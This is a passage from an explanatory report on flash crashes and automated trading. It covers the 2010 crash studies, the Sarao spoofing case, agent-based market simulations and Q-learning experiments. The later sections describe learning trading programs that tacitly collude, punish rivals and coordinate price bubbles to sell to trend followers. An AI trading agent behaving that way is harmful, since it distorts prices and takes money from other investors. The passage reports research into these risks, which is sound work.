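The automatic pauses protected the firms that used them, but when many firms paused together, sellers had almost nobody to sell to. The regulators listed this among their main lessons, and the SEC soon approved trading halts for individual shares.

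### Whether high-speed firms caused it

The regulators described high-speed firms selling aggressively as the price fell, which left open whether those firms had panicked. Kirilenko and his co-authors tested this with a record of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6. For each trade, the record listed the buying and selling accounts, the price, the quantity, the time to the second, and which side's order had been waiting in the book.

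"The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market" sorts more than 15,000 accounts by their activity on May 3, 4 and 5, 2010, the three days before the crash. An account counts as an intermediary if it traded regularly but never held much relative to its trading. The paper calls the 16 busiest intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest, nearly 190 on a typical day, Market Makers. Because the labels are based only on the earlier days, an account's conduct in the crash could not affect its label.

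They then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings changed with how the price had moved in that second and the 20 before it. For the 16 high-speed accounts, the relationship during the fall was statistically about the same as on the three earlier days. For the smaller market makers it changed. The quantities explain how normal behaviour could still make the fall worse:

| On May 6 | E-mini contracts |
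|---|---|
| The fund company's planned sale | 75,000 |
| What it sold from 2:32 to 2:45 | about 35,000 |
| Long-term investors' net selling minus their net buying in those minutes | about 30,000 |
| Most that the high-speed accounts held together | about 4,000 |
| Most that the smaller market makers held together | about 1,500 |
| Buy orders left in the book at 2:45:28 | fewer than 1,050 |

High-speed firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts combined. When they get near that level they sell, and on an ordinary day other traders buy. On May 6 they sold 2,000 contracts into a nearly empty order book. So the selling that regulators called "aggressive" and the unchanged behaviour that Kirilenko found can be the same conduct.

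The high-speed accounts traded differently from a traditional market maker, who buys when others are selling and earns money when the price comes back. In Kirilenko and colleagues' data for May 3 to 5, these accounts did 34% of all the buying that took up waiting offers. Their share was 58% in the last 100 contracts before the best offer moved up and only 15% in the first 100 contracts afterwards, so they were buying the last of the cheaper offers just before the price rose. They sold in the same way just before the price fell, and the pattern was similar on the day of the crash.

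The study's trade records left out orders that never traded, so they can't show who withdrew bids from the book. Prices and holdings also affect each other, and the researchers made no claim about which caused which. The main finding still matters for anyone who tests trading agents. The programs behaved much as they always did, and the trouble came from the state of the market around them, so a test that looked for strange behaviour under stress would have passed them.

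### A broken link between markets

According to Kirilenko and his co-authors, the arbitrage traders absorbed most of the 30,000-contract gap in the table, probably because they could sell shares elsewhere at the same time. Without them, futures sellers can draw only on demand within the futures market.

According to Kirilenko's paper, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* argues that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. The market would then have split into pools, each with too few buyers. Consistent with this, a study by Madhavan, also cited in Kirilenko's paper, found that the funds whose shares fell to placeholder prices were ones whose trading was spread over relatively many venues.

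At 2:45:28, SPY still had about 25% of its morning buy orders, while the E-mini had less than 1%. But SPY's book had been far smaller to begin with, so its remaining orders equaled only about 1,200 E-minis. A working link between the two markets would have roughly doubled the bids an E-mini seller could reach, to a little over 2,000 contracts, with 40,000 still to sell. New bids arrive all the time, so a count at one instant understates how much a link would help over several minutes. The breakdown of the link probably made the last part of the fall steeper, but it's hard to see it as the main cause.

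Menkveld and Yueshen also examined the trading of the fund company's program and found that about half its orders were market orders, which sell at once at whatever price is available. This contradicted Nanex, a market data firm, which had argued that the program never sent orders that would trade immediately. If Nanex had been right, the program would only have waited for buyers to come to it and would not have pushed the price down directly.

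### The spoofing case

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the CFTC sued Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who was his company's only employee. It accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes how Sarao's main program worked. It placed four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini's order book, starting at least three price steps above the best offer, where they were unlikely to trade. When the price changed, the program moved all the orders with it, usually within half a second. Many traders and trading programs add up the orders on each side of the book and expect the price to fall when sell orders exceed buy orders. They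 saw the extra orders and sold, which let Sarao buy at a lower price. He placed 19,888 of these orders over several years, and only 90 traded, even in part. The program earned him at least $9.7 million.

On May 6, 2010, Sarao ran his trading program for more than four hours. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reported that the program changed its orders over 81,000 times that day, and that only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth from $170 million to more than $200 million and made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders in the book. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, which the CFTC linked to the loss of liquidity.

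The timing weakens the case that he caused the crash. He cancelled the orders at 2:40 New York time, a minute before the steep part of the fall began and five minutes before the low. He also switched the program on 3,653 times over the years without a comparable crash. While it was running, the price fell by an average of more than one tick, the smallest step in which the E-mini trades, compared with more than 200 ticks in the crash. But false orders may do more damage when there are few other orders in the market, and traders who had already sold because of them didn't buy back when he cancelled them.

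Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash, and the evidence supports little more than that. Most of the fall can be explained without his trades, by a thin order book, a sale made without regard to price, firms that could hold very little and then withdrew, and perhaps a broken link between markets.

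### Other crashes, other mechanisms

Sarao gave false information to programs that read the order book. On April 23, 2013, hackers spread false news instead, taking over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posting that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 lost roughly 1% within minutes, about $136 billion in value, and recovered within minutes once the agency and the White House denied the story. It is uncertain how much of the selling came from programs that scan news and how much from people, but either way the sellers' errors were correlated. The loss was brief because the claim was easy to check, whereas a forged company filing might take hours to disprove.

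The main problem in October 1987 was a selling rule called portfolio insurance, which many pension funds used to limit their losses. It sold more shares or futures the further prices fell. The presidential task force that investigated, chaired by Nicholas Brady, estimated that such strategies covered at least $60 billion of shares, and that a 10% fall called for selling about a fifth of them, or $12 billion. Prices fell about 10% in the three trading days before Monday, October 19, but the insured funds sold less than $4 billion. Other traders knew that the rest of the selling was coming. On Monday the Dow fell 22.6%, still the largest one-day percentage loss in its history. The economist Richard Roll pointed out in 1988 that most other countries' markets also crashed that month, including many with little computerised trading. Portfolio insurance therefore probably deepened the American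 crash rather than starting it.

Software now makes these forced sales automatically. On cryptocurrency exchanges, a customer with $1,000 can control $10,000 of bitcoin. A 10% fall would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange's program sells the position shortly before that. On October 10, 2025, President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and prices dropped. Within a day, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions held with borrowed money, belonging to over 1.6 million traders, according to the data firm CoinGlass. It warned that the true total was probably higher because some exchanges disclose only part of their forced sales. Each forced sale pushed prices closer to the next customer's limit. When some exchanges ran short of buyers, their programs also closed profitable bets on falling prices, so traders who had used them to offset losses elsewhere lost that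 protection.

From August 7 to 9, 2007, many quantitative funds lost heavily at the same time, though they had never coordinated. These funds bought the shares that their formulas favoured and bet against the ones that they didn't, aiming to earn money whichever way the market went. Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' books, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. It lost 6.85% in three days and regained 5.92% on the fourth. They inferred that one or more large funds had quickly closed their positions, perhaps to raise cash, and that this had moved prices against every fund with similar positions, some of which then had to sell too. The S&P 500 rose on the first two days, so the losses were not visible in the index then. The funds seem to have discovered how similar they were by losing money together.

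On October 15, 2014, US government bonds had a flash crash in reverse. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on the ten-year bond fell by 0.16 percentage points and its price jumped, then both returned to their earlier levels. Five government agencies investigated and reported nine months later. They found no single cause and no news in those minutes that would justify the move. Liquidity had been thinning beforehand, as high-speed firms offered smaller quantities and banks' dealers widened their spreads. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that the 2010 crash had seemed an isolated event until this one, and that such episodes may be part of a "new normal". An investigation that looks for a trigger may not find one, because a market with a high enough *k* can turn a small, ordinary order into a large move.

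### One firm's faulty program

On August 1, 2012, a program at Knight Capital, then one of the largest American market makers, malfunctioned on its own. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new software reused an old switch, which on the eighth server turned on a function that Knight had stopped using years before. That function no longer tracked whether an order had already been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

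In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on the old function there too. Knight lost more than $460 million, and a rival acquired it the following year.

Knight's trading contributed to price moves of over 10% in 37 stocks, but the market as a whole kept functioning. Other firms' programs did not have Knight's fault, and many of them took the other side of its trades. Knight also bore the losses from its own mistake, so it had a strong reason to stop. In May 2010, by contrast, the programs at the centre of the crash did more or less what their owners had set them up to do, and no firm could have stopped the fall by fixing its own software. Checking each trading agent for faults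 would help with cases like Knight's, but it would have found little to fix in 2010.

### What investigators could reconstruct

The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) appeared 12 days after the crash. The full findings came out on September 30, nearly five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. An advisory committee's recommendations followed in February 2011. Kirilenko and his co-authors first submitted their paper in December 2010, and the journal accepted it in June 2016. The case against Sarao did not begin until 2015.

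The delay in Sarao's case had a lot to do with which records investigators look at. A list of completed trades, like the one Kirilenko used, would show almost nothing of a program that changed its orders 81,000 times and traded 81 contracts. Only the record of cancelled orders reveals the program's activity, and Sarao's emails asking programmers for help moving the market revealed what the orders were for.

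Other facts came from interviews. Firms could explain why their programs had paused, because people had written the rules and chosen the limits. Nobody at a firm could give the same kind of answer about a strategy that a program had learned for itself, or about an order that a language model placed after reading a news story. The agent's own records would have to supply it:

| What investigators wanted to know | What told them in past cases | What an AI agent's records would need |
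|---|---|---|
| Why a program sold | Its written rule, such as 9% of volume | The exact version of the model, its instructions and limits, and a saved copy of anything it had learned by that moment |
| What a trader knew at the time | Interviews | Every price, message and document the agent received, and when it arrived |
| Whether orders were genuine | Cancelled orders and Sarao's emails | Every order the agent placed, changed or cancelled, linked to the output that led to it |
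| Which traders were alike | Trading patterns, sorted afterwards | Which accounts shared a model, a data source or an automatic risk rule |

Investigators would also need more precise timestamps, from clocks synchronized across firms, to tell which of two agents reacted to the other. The times in Kirilenko's data are to the nearest second, but Sarao's orders moved in half a second, and the E-mini's price fell 1.7% in about 14 seconds.

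With these records, an investigator could put the agent back in the same situation and see what it does, which was impossible with the people who traded on May 6. The investigator could remove one headline from its input, run it again and check whether it still sells. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so this would take many runs, and the result would be a probability that it sells. That would still be better evidence than the explanation the model wrote at the time, which may not reflect what led to the order. The test works only if the company that supplies the model has kept the old version. It may need to keep it for years, since the investigation into May 6 was still producing new findings six years later.

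## Simulations with rule-based traders

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which market outcomes arise from many simulated traders, each following its own rules. Because researchers write every rule, they can remove one type of trader, repeat the same simulated day thousands of times and count the crashes. They can't do this with the real market, so nobody can replay May 6, 2010 with the fund company's program removed to see whether prices would still have collapsed.

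### Building a simulated market

An agent-based market model needs traders, a rule for each type of trader, and a matching engine, the program that pairs buy and sell orders as an exchange does. Most models mix value traders, trend followers, market makers and noise traders.

Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues (2014), in *Rock around the Clock*, simulate 10,000 slow traders and 100 fast ones, and each step of their model stands for one minute. Suppose the price closed at $102 two minutes ago and at $100 one minute ago, and the fundamental value is $101. The next minute goes like this:

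1. The slow traders whose turn has come place orders. A value trader's order is 0.04 × (101 − 100), so it buys 0.04 units. A trend follower's order is 0.04 × (100 − 102), so it sells 0.08 units. The program adds a random amount to each order and sets its price within a dollar or so of $100.
2. Each fast trader checks the last price move, which was just under 2%, against its own trigger, which lies somewhere between 0 and 20%. About ten of the hundred act. Each one tosses a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, then prices its order just beyond the best price on the other side of the book.
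3. The matching engine pairs the highest bids with the lowest offers. The highest price at which anyone traded becomes the closing price.
4. The program deletes the fast traders' unfilled orders, while the slow traders' orders can wait up to 20 minutes. Slow traders then compare what the value rule and the trend rule would have earned, and choose one for their next turn.

A run repeats these steps 1,200 times, and Jacob Leal and colleagues did 50 runs with different random numbers.

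Researchers then check whether the simulated prices show patterns shared by nearly all real markets. One price change does little to predict the direction of the next, volatile periods come in clusters, and very large moves happen far more often than a bell curve predicts. *The deeds of speed*, a Bank of England working paper by Kårvik, Noss and colleagues (2018), also calibrated its model to a particular market, the sterling-dollar exchange rate in the week of October 3, 2016. It searched for the values of five settings that best reproduced eight statistics from that market. With the best values, 53% of simulated days matched all eight.

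### Traders with no strategy

The simplest simulated traders have no strategy. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) describes how he invented them. After the 1987 crash, he taught a course on program trading, and his students wanted to test their programs against one of his. He and Dhananjay Gode wrote a one-line program that picked prices at random.

Each experiment in Gode and Sunder (1993), *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, had 12 traders. Each buyer privately knew what a unit was worth to it, and each seller knew its own cost. If a buyer values a unit at $120 and the seller's cost is $40, their trade creates a gain of $80, whatever the price. The random buyers bid anything from zero up to their own value, and the random sellers asked anything from their cost up to $200. These limits kept them from trading at a loss, but they had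 no memory and didn't learn.

Random traders that were barred from making losing trades captured about 99% of the possible gains, roughly the same as business students trading in the same market. Sunder and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain this. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that when they allowed losing trades, the random traders' share of the gains fell to about 90% and prices stopped converging.

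The market's rules largely determine the outcome. Suppose a seller has one item that cost nothing, and two buyers each make one random bid. The item is worth $120 to one buyer and less to the other, and the higher bid wins.

| Value to the other buyer | Chance that the wrong buyer wins | Gain lost if so | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 8% | $100 | $8.33 |
| $60 | 25% | $60 | $15.00 |
| $110 | 46% | $10 | $4.58 |

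The less a buyer values the item compared with its rivals, the less often it wins, which limits the average loss. Sunder reports that this loss never exceeds a quarter of the gain, however many buyers compete, provided that bids are binding and the highest one wins. Letting sellers name prices too reduces the maximum average loss to 19%.

Later work qualified the result. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that random traders' average price can be far from the equilibrium price when the supply and demand curves have different shapes. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* argues that the traders are more rational than their name suggests, since refusing every loss is already a sensible rule. Wright and Wellman, in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, used reinforcement learning to find strategies that beat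 random traders, though well-tuned random traders earned nearly as much.

For market stability, the main limitation is that gains from trade depend on who ends up with the goods, so they can be high even when prices are erratic. Prices in Sunder's random market varied more than in the students' market. The traders also knew what each unit was worth to them, so they had no reason to guess what others would pay later. Share traders make such guesses all the time, and trend following depends on them.

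Market rules do affect stability, though. Ladley describes a study by Bollerslev and Domowitz that also used random traders and varied how many waiting orders the order book could hold, from one to six. As the book got longer, prices became less volatile and spreads narrowed, although the traders behaved just as before.

### Switching between value and trend

In 1998 the economists William Brock and Cars Hommes modelled traders who choose between two forecasts. The value forecast says that the price will return to fundamental value, and it costs money because it takes research. The trend forecast says that any gap between price and value will grow, and it is free. Traders move towards whichever has earned more lately:

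share using the trend forecast = 1/(1 + e^(−β × D)),

where *D* is how much more the trend forecast has earned and *β* is how strongly traders respond to the difference. If *β* is zero, they ignore profits and split evenly. If it is large, nearly all of them switch at once.

When the price is close to fundamental value, both forecasts are about right, so the trend forecast comes out ahead by the cost of the research. Call that cost 1. Suppose also that trend followers expect a gap to grow by 20% per period and that money earns 10% elsewhere. Today's gap then changes by a factor of 1.2/1.1 times the share of trend followers:

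| β | Share using the trend forecast | A $1 gap becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | $0.80 |
| 2 | 88% | $0.96 |
| 3 | 95% | $1.04 |

Above a *β* of about 2.4, small gaps between price and value grow instead of closing, even without any news. Just past that point, the price settles at a level that is too high or too low. With faster switching, it begins to cycle. As the gap widens, research becomes worth its cost, so traders return to the value forecast and the price comes back. Research is then no longer worth its cost, and they abandon it again. With even faster switching, the cycles become chaotic, meaning they never repeat and a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different path.

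The instability requires a strong trend forecast. If trend followers expected the gap between price and fundamental value to grow by less than 10%, the gap in this example would close however fast traders switched strategies. But if the forecast is strong enough, faster switching can destabilise a market that was stable before. People often stay with a losing strategy out of habit or because changing is a nuisance. An AI agent that reviews its strategy every evening has neither reason to stay, so a market full of such agents probably has a higher *β*.

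### Three simulated flash crashes

**A large seller.** *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500* (Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues, 2012) simulates the futures market in which the 2010 crash began. It uses that market's order records to set how often each type of trader places orders, how large the orders are and how far they are from the best price. *Agent Based Model of the E-Mini Future* (Hayes, Paddrik and colleagues, 2012) lists the types. The simulated volumes below are from *Effects of Limit Order Book Information Level on Market Stability Metrics* (Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues, 2014), a later paper on the same model.

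| Type of trader | Real accounts | Time between orders | Most contracts held | Share of real volume | Share of simulated volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed | 16 | 0.35 seconds | 3,000 | 38% | 38% |
| Market makers | 176 | 20 seconds | 120 | 10% | 10% |
| Opportunistic | 5,808 | 2 minutes | 120 | 33% | 31% |
| Long-term buyers | 1,268 | 1 minute | no limit | 9% | 10% |
| Long-term sellers | 1,276 | 1 minute | no limit | 9% | 10% |
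| Small | 6,880 | 2 hours | 30 | 1% | 1% |

Most of these traders choose at random whether to buy or sell, unless they are near their limits. High-speed traders follow the order book. If there are 300 contracts at the best bid and 700 at the best offer, they have a 30% chance of buying and a 70% chance of selling, which amplifies any imbalance.

The researchers then added a program that, like the one in 2010, sold a fixed percentage of the previous minute's volume. They ran the market 2,000 times, varying only the percentage, from 0 to 9. The probability of a crash rose steeply above about 4%. This fits the feedback multiplier *k*. For *k* to reach 1, each contract the program sells would have to change hands 25 times in the next minute at 4%, but only about 11 times at 9%.

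The 2012 paper concluded that its experiments confirmed the leading explanation of the crash. The experiments show that a seller like this is enough to cause a crash in a market like this one, but not that it caused the real crash. The simulations are also useful for testing warning signs, because there have been few large crashes to test them on. Measures that used the full order book gave the best warnings, about a minute ahead, and the researchers checked them against two real crashes.

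**Fast traders without a large seller.** The market in *Rock around the Clock* crashes often even though it has no large seller. Jacob Leal and colleagues counted a crash whenever the price fell at least 5% and recovered within 30 minutes. Runs with the 100 fast traders averaged 8.8 crashes, each lasting about 14 minutes, while runs without them had no crashes and a quarter of the volatility.

The cause is the coin toss in step 2. When prices have been calm, only a few fast traders act, so their coin tosses can easily land mostly the same way. With ten active traders, the chance that at least eight sell is about 5%. With all hundred active, the chance that at least 80 sell is less than one in a billion. A crash then ends the imbalance, because the big price move triggers many more fast traders, whose orders are split about evenly between buying and selling.

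Jacob Leal and colleagues also varied how long fast traders left unfilled orders in the book. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Minutes an order stays | Crashes per run | Average length in minutes | Total minutes of crash, out of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 14.1 | 124 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 17.4 | 54 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 20.1 | 43 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 24.0 | 24 |

When orders stay in the book longer, crashes are rarer but recovery is slower, because old orders at low prices are still there when the market turns. The researchers call the effect ambiguous, but longer-lasting orders do better in the last column. Part of the drop in crashes may come from how a crash is defined. One that takes 31 minutes to recover doesn't count, so slower recoveries leave more crashes uncounted. But volatility also fell by about two thirds, so the market probably did become calmer.

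Kårvik and colleagues simulate a market with only five traders: a value trader, a momentum trader (who follows trends), a noise trader and two market makers. Every second, each trader has some chance of being able to trade. In the calibrated version, the value trader acts about every seven seconds and the momentum trader about every 33, and prices stay orderly.

The researchers then made the momentum trader and one of the market makers much faster. Now a large random sale could start a crash. The fast market maker took it as a sign of bad news, lowered its price and withdrew most of its orders. The momentum trader sold because the price was falling, which led the market maker to pull back further. The price kept falling until the value trader next had a chance to trade and bought. Crashes became more frequent as the gap in speed grew, and large ones occurred only when both traders were fast.

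| Model | What starts a crash | What makes crashes more frequent | What speeds up recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddrik and colleagues | A program that sells a share of recent volume | A larger share, especially above 4% | Not tested, since only the seller's share varied |
| Jacob Leal and colleagues | A chance run of sell orders from a few fast traders | Fast traders cancelling unfilled orders sooner | The same quick cancelling, and more fast traders becoming active |
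| Kårvik and colleagues | A large random sale | A wider gap in speed between fast and slow traders | The value trader acting sooner |

### Different rules, same statistics

Crashes have three different causes in these models, and each model produces prices with realistic patterns. Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2022), in *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*, add another cause by setting off small crashes with a trader that sends sudden bursts of orders. Veryzhenko and Oriol, in *Post Flash Crash Recovery*, review earlier models and find that high-speed traders are to blame for crashes in some but not in others.

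Jacob Leal and colleagues' simulated market reproduced the usual patterns in real prices both with and without fast traders. But it crashed only when the fast traders were present, about nine times per run. A match with real price patterns therefore proves little, since those patterns alone cannot show which version is more realistic.

Very different traders can pass the same tests because much of the pattern comes from the order book. In *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005) tested a model in which all orders are random against data from the London Stock Exchange, and it explained 96% of the variation in spreads across stocks. By contrast, the large investors in *MarketSim* (2026) take guidance from language models, and the simulation reproduces all five patterns its developers checked.

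The patterns also describe the shape of price changes more than their size. In *Rock around the Clock*, the fundamental value moves by about 1% in a typical minute, about as much as a share index moves in a day, so a 5% fall is much less unusual there than it was in 2010.

The calibration in *The deeds of speed* is stricter, because it matches sizes as well. But it applies to the version of the model without fast traders, which has no flash crashes. The researchers got crashes by moving the speeds away from the values that fit the data. Their finding that a speed gap causes crashes therefore depends on the traders' rules being right, and fitting the model to price data did little to test those rules.

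The futures model's strength is that it draws on records of individual accounts, which give better evidence. Its traders place orders as often as the real ones did, at similar sizes and distances from the best price. The close match in trading volumes is weaker evidence for the model, since the order rates came from the same data. Predicting something that played no part in building the model, such as how prices behave in a different crash, would be a harder test.

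Hayes and colleagues warn that such models can't accurately predict figures like volatility, though they can show the shape of a trade-off when a rule changes. They tested a rule that set a minimum time for traders to leave each order in place, and found that volatility fell as they raised the minimum to as much as 1.25 seconds. They kept the traders' behaviour the same throughout, and wrote that this assumption would most likely fail in the real world. Kårvik and colleagues make the same point about their own work.

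None of the three crash models varies the share of trading done by AI agents. The closest they come is varying how many traders are fast or how fast they are, and speed is only one way an AI agent differs from a person. Their traders also can't learn. The momentum trader in *The deeds of speed* will follow the same rule in the next crash even if it sold near the bottom of every earlier one.

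## Experiments with traders that learn by trial and error

Unlike the simulated traders with fixed rules, traders that learn change their strategies in response to results. Most experiments with them use Q-learning, because researchers can inspect the program's table of estimated profits to see why it trades as it does.

### Inside a Q-learner

A Q-learner's table has a row for each situation, called a state, and a column for each action. Each entry includes profit from later rounds as well as the current one. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which two such programs trade. The state consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With 31 price levels, 10 possible values for each asset and 15 order sizes, each program has a table of 3,100 rows and 46,500 entries to fill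 in.

After every round, the program updates one entry, the one for the state it was in and the action it took:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + ρ × best entry in the next state).

Here α is the weight on new results, and ρ is how much a dollar next round is worth compared with a dollar now. Dou and colleagues mostly set α to 0.01 and ρ to 0.95. Suppose the entry for buying 150 units in some state is $1,000. The program buys them, earns $60, and lands in a state whose best entry is $1,100. The entry becomes

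0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × (60 + 0.95 × 1,100) = $1,001.05.

The entries are much larger than one round's profit because they include discounted future profits. With a discount factor of 0.95, a profit of $60 every round forever is worth 60/(1 − 0.95) = $1,200.

The last term in the formula makes a trade's entry depend on the state that follows it. A trade that earns a lot today but leads to a state where every action earns little will end up with a low entry.

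At first the program picks every action at random. In this experiment, the chance of a random pick at a given asset value then halves about every 1.4 million times that value comes up. Late in training the program almost never experiments, so an entry that is wrong by then tends to stay wrong.

Economists first worried about how such programs would affect the prices of goods. Waltman and Kaymak reported in 2008 that Q-learning firms usually earned more than firms in competition should. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed how pricing programs keep prices high. When one program cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually raised their prices again, though they had no way to communicate. This is algorithmic collusion, in which programs, without any agreement, compete less than they would if each were maximizing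 its profit in a single round.

Sellers of goods can see each other's prices, but a trader in a financial market sees only one price, which combines everyone's orders. It was therefore unclear whether trading programs could police each other in the same way.

### Why informed traders gain by holding back

Dou and colleagues built on Kyle's model of informed trading. In each round, traders buy and sell a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. Two Q-learners receive the asset's future payoff as an input and trade alongside noise traders. A large group of other investors ignores news, buying when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and selling when it is above. A market maker sets the price using a record of the last 10,000 rounds.

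In the main version, each unit that the programs buy raises the price by about 0.2 cents, if the model's units are dollars. Take an asset worth $1 more than average. The formulas for competing traders and for a cartel, meaning traders who act as one, give these orders:

| | Each trader buys | Price rises by | Profit per trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 | 67 cents | $55.56 |
| Both act as a cartel | 125 | 50 cents | $62.50 |
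| One breaks the cartel | 188 and 125 | 63 cents | $70.31 and $46.88 |

A trader earns the most by breaking the cartel while the other sticks to it, so in a single round both would break it and end up competing. The researchers scored each simulation from 0, the profit of competing traders, to 1, the profit of a perfect cartel. They ran each setting 1,000 times.

### Punishment triggered by prices

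When there was almost no noise trading, the programs scored about 0.75, which means they earned roughly 10% more than competing traders. To find out why neither program traded more heavily to increase its own profit, the researchers waited until the programs had stopped changing, then forced one to do so for a round. It earned more at the other's expense. In the next round, both programs traded heavily and earned less than usual.

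The programs can't see each other's orders, but a price that has moved further than the asset's value justifies is a sign that somebody traded heavily. A random order from outside could set off the same punishment. An order 0.25% as large as a program's usual trade had no effect, while orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all produced about the same response, so the punishment is either triggered or not, and doesn't grow with the size of the order. When the researchers deleted the last price from the programs' state, the score fell to zero, which is the best evidence that the threat of punishment kept profits up.

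Neither program reasons about its rival. Their tables change in stages:

1. Early on, both programs trade at random, and against a random rival large orders earn the most. Both tables fill up with high entries for large orders.
2. As random picks fade, both programs place large orders all the time. Prices move a long way, profits are poor, and the entries for that state sink.
3. Now and then the price is moderate. The programs still place large orders, but each one leads back to the poor state, which drags its entry down. The entries for small orders barely change, because the programs hardly ever place them.
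4. Eventually the entries for large orders fall below those for small ones. Both programs switch to small orders, prices stay moderate and profits improve, which raises the entries for small orders further. After an extreme price, a large order is still the best choice, and this is the punishment.

### Strategies abandoned after bad luck

The researchers then raised noise trading to about 100 units a round, nearly as much as a program's own order. Prices no longer showed who had traded heavily, and the programs did not learn to punish heavy trading. When the researchers forced one program to trade more, the other carried on as before. The programs still earned more than competing traders would have.

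They did so because they never recovered from bad luck. Suppose the same asset is worth $1 more than average and noise traders happen to buy 200 units, which raises the price by 40 cents. If both programs place competitive orders, the price rises by $1.07 in total and each loses about $11. If both place cartel-sized orders, it rises by 90 cents and each earns $12.50. The loss lowers the entry for the competitive order, so the program stops placing that order and never corrects the entry. Good luck has no lasting effect, because the program keeps placing the order and later results correct the entry. Over millions of rounds, the programs drop the riskiest strategies, which here are also the most competitive.

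Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning and label it "artificial stupidity", and punishment "artificial intelligence". When few investors ignored news, over-pruning appeared at every level of noise. In that case the market maker infers the asset's value from the order flow, so informed traders have to keep their orders small, and the price mostly reflects noise.

Over-pruning also makes learners make mistakes in the same direction. The random traders of Gode and Sunder did well in a market whose rules limited the damage from each mistake. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that such results assume traders make mistakes independently, and that agents with similar training data may make the same ones.

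Both kinds of collusion made prices less accurate and markets less liquid. In the example above, competing traders leave the price 33 cents short of the asset's value. Traders with a score of 0.75 would buy about 146 units each and leave it 42 cents short. Their profit would be about a tenth higher, and the pricing error a quarter larger. These losses of everyday accuracy don't make crashes more likely by themselves. Punishing a rival here means competing harder, which moves the price closer to the asset's value.

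### Learning market makers

Programs that learn to hold back threaten stability more when they are market makers, because everyone who needs to sell in a hurry depends on their quotes. *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2023) had Q-learners quote prices to clients who might be better informed. The programs learned to protect themselves against better-informed clients and to adjust their quotes after each trade, as theory predicts. They also charged more than competing market makers would, though the extra charge shrank as the number of programs rose.

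A firm would more likely use deep learning, which replaces the crude Q-learning table with a neural network. Cont and Xiong (2024), in *Dynamics of Market Making Algorithms in Dealer Markets*, used it in a simulated market where dealers compete for clients' orders. Their programs also settled on spreads above the competitive level without sharing any information, so the result doesn't depend on tables.

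### Pushing a price up in order to sell

The Q-learners described so far react to the last round. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes experiments with learning programs that also plan ahead by estimating how today's trades will change tomorrow's opportunities. The simulated market includes trend followers, as well as cautious traders who bet against wrong prices but can't bet enough to correct them.

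When trend following was strong, the planning programs learned to exploit it. Goldstein, who worked on the experiments, explains that after good news, the programs buy heavily at the same time and push the price above the asset's value. Trend followers join in, the programs sell to them, and the price falls back. The simpler Q-learners did not trade this way.

This is harder to sustain than holding back. Once the price is far too high, each program would gain by selling before the other. Punishment is also weak if a program does not join in at the start, because no bubble has formed yet and there is little profit to take away. According to Dou, the programs overcame both problems with a layered version of the price-triggered punishment.

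The informed traders in the theory of De Long and his co-authors also amplify a trend, but each acts alone, while these programs learned to time their buying and selling together. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar amplification mathematically for exchanges where a formula sets the price. On those exchanges, the outcome depends partly on where the traders' learning starts.

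The scheme depends on trend followers who keep buying despite their losses. If they also learned from those losses, they would probably buy less after a few of these episodes, and the programs would earn less from causing them. But many human investors keep chasing rising prices, and an AI agent whose owner has told it to buy whatever is going up may have to do the same.

Prices can also drift too high without any trader gaining at another's expense. In *The Invisible Handshake* (2025), a learning market maker and a learning trader both own some of the asset, so a higher price makes both richer on paper. Without communicating, they learn to keep the price above the level the news would otherwise have produced. Neither can bet on a fall, so one of the usual checks on high prices is missing.

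### How much depends on the set-up

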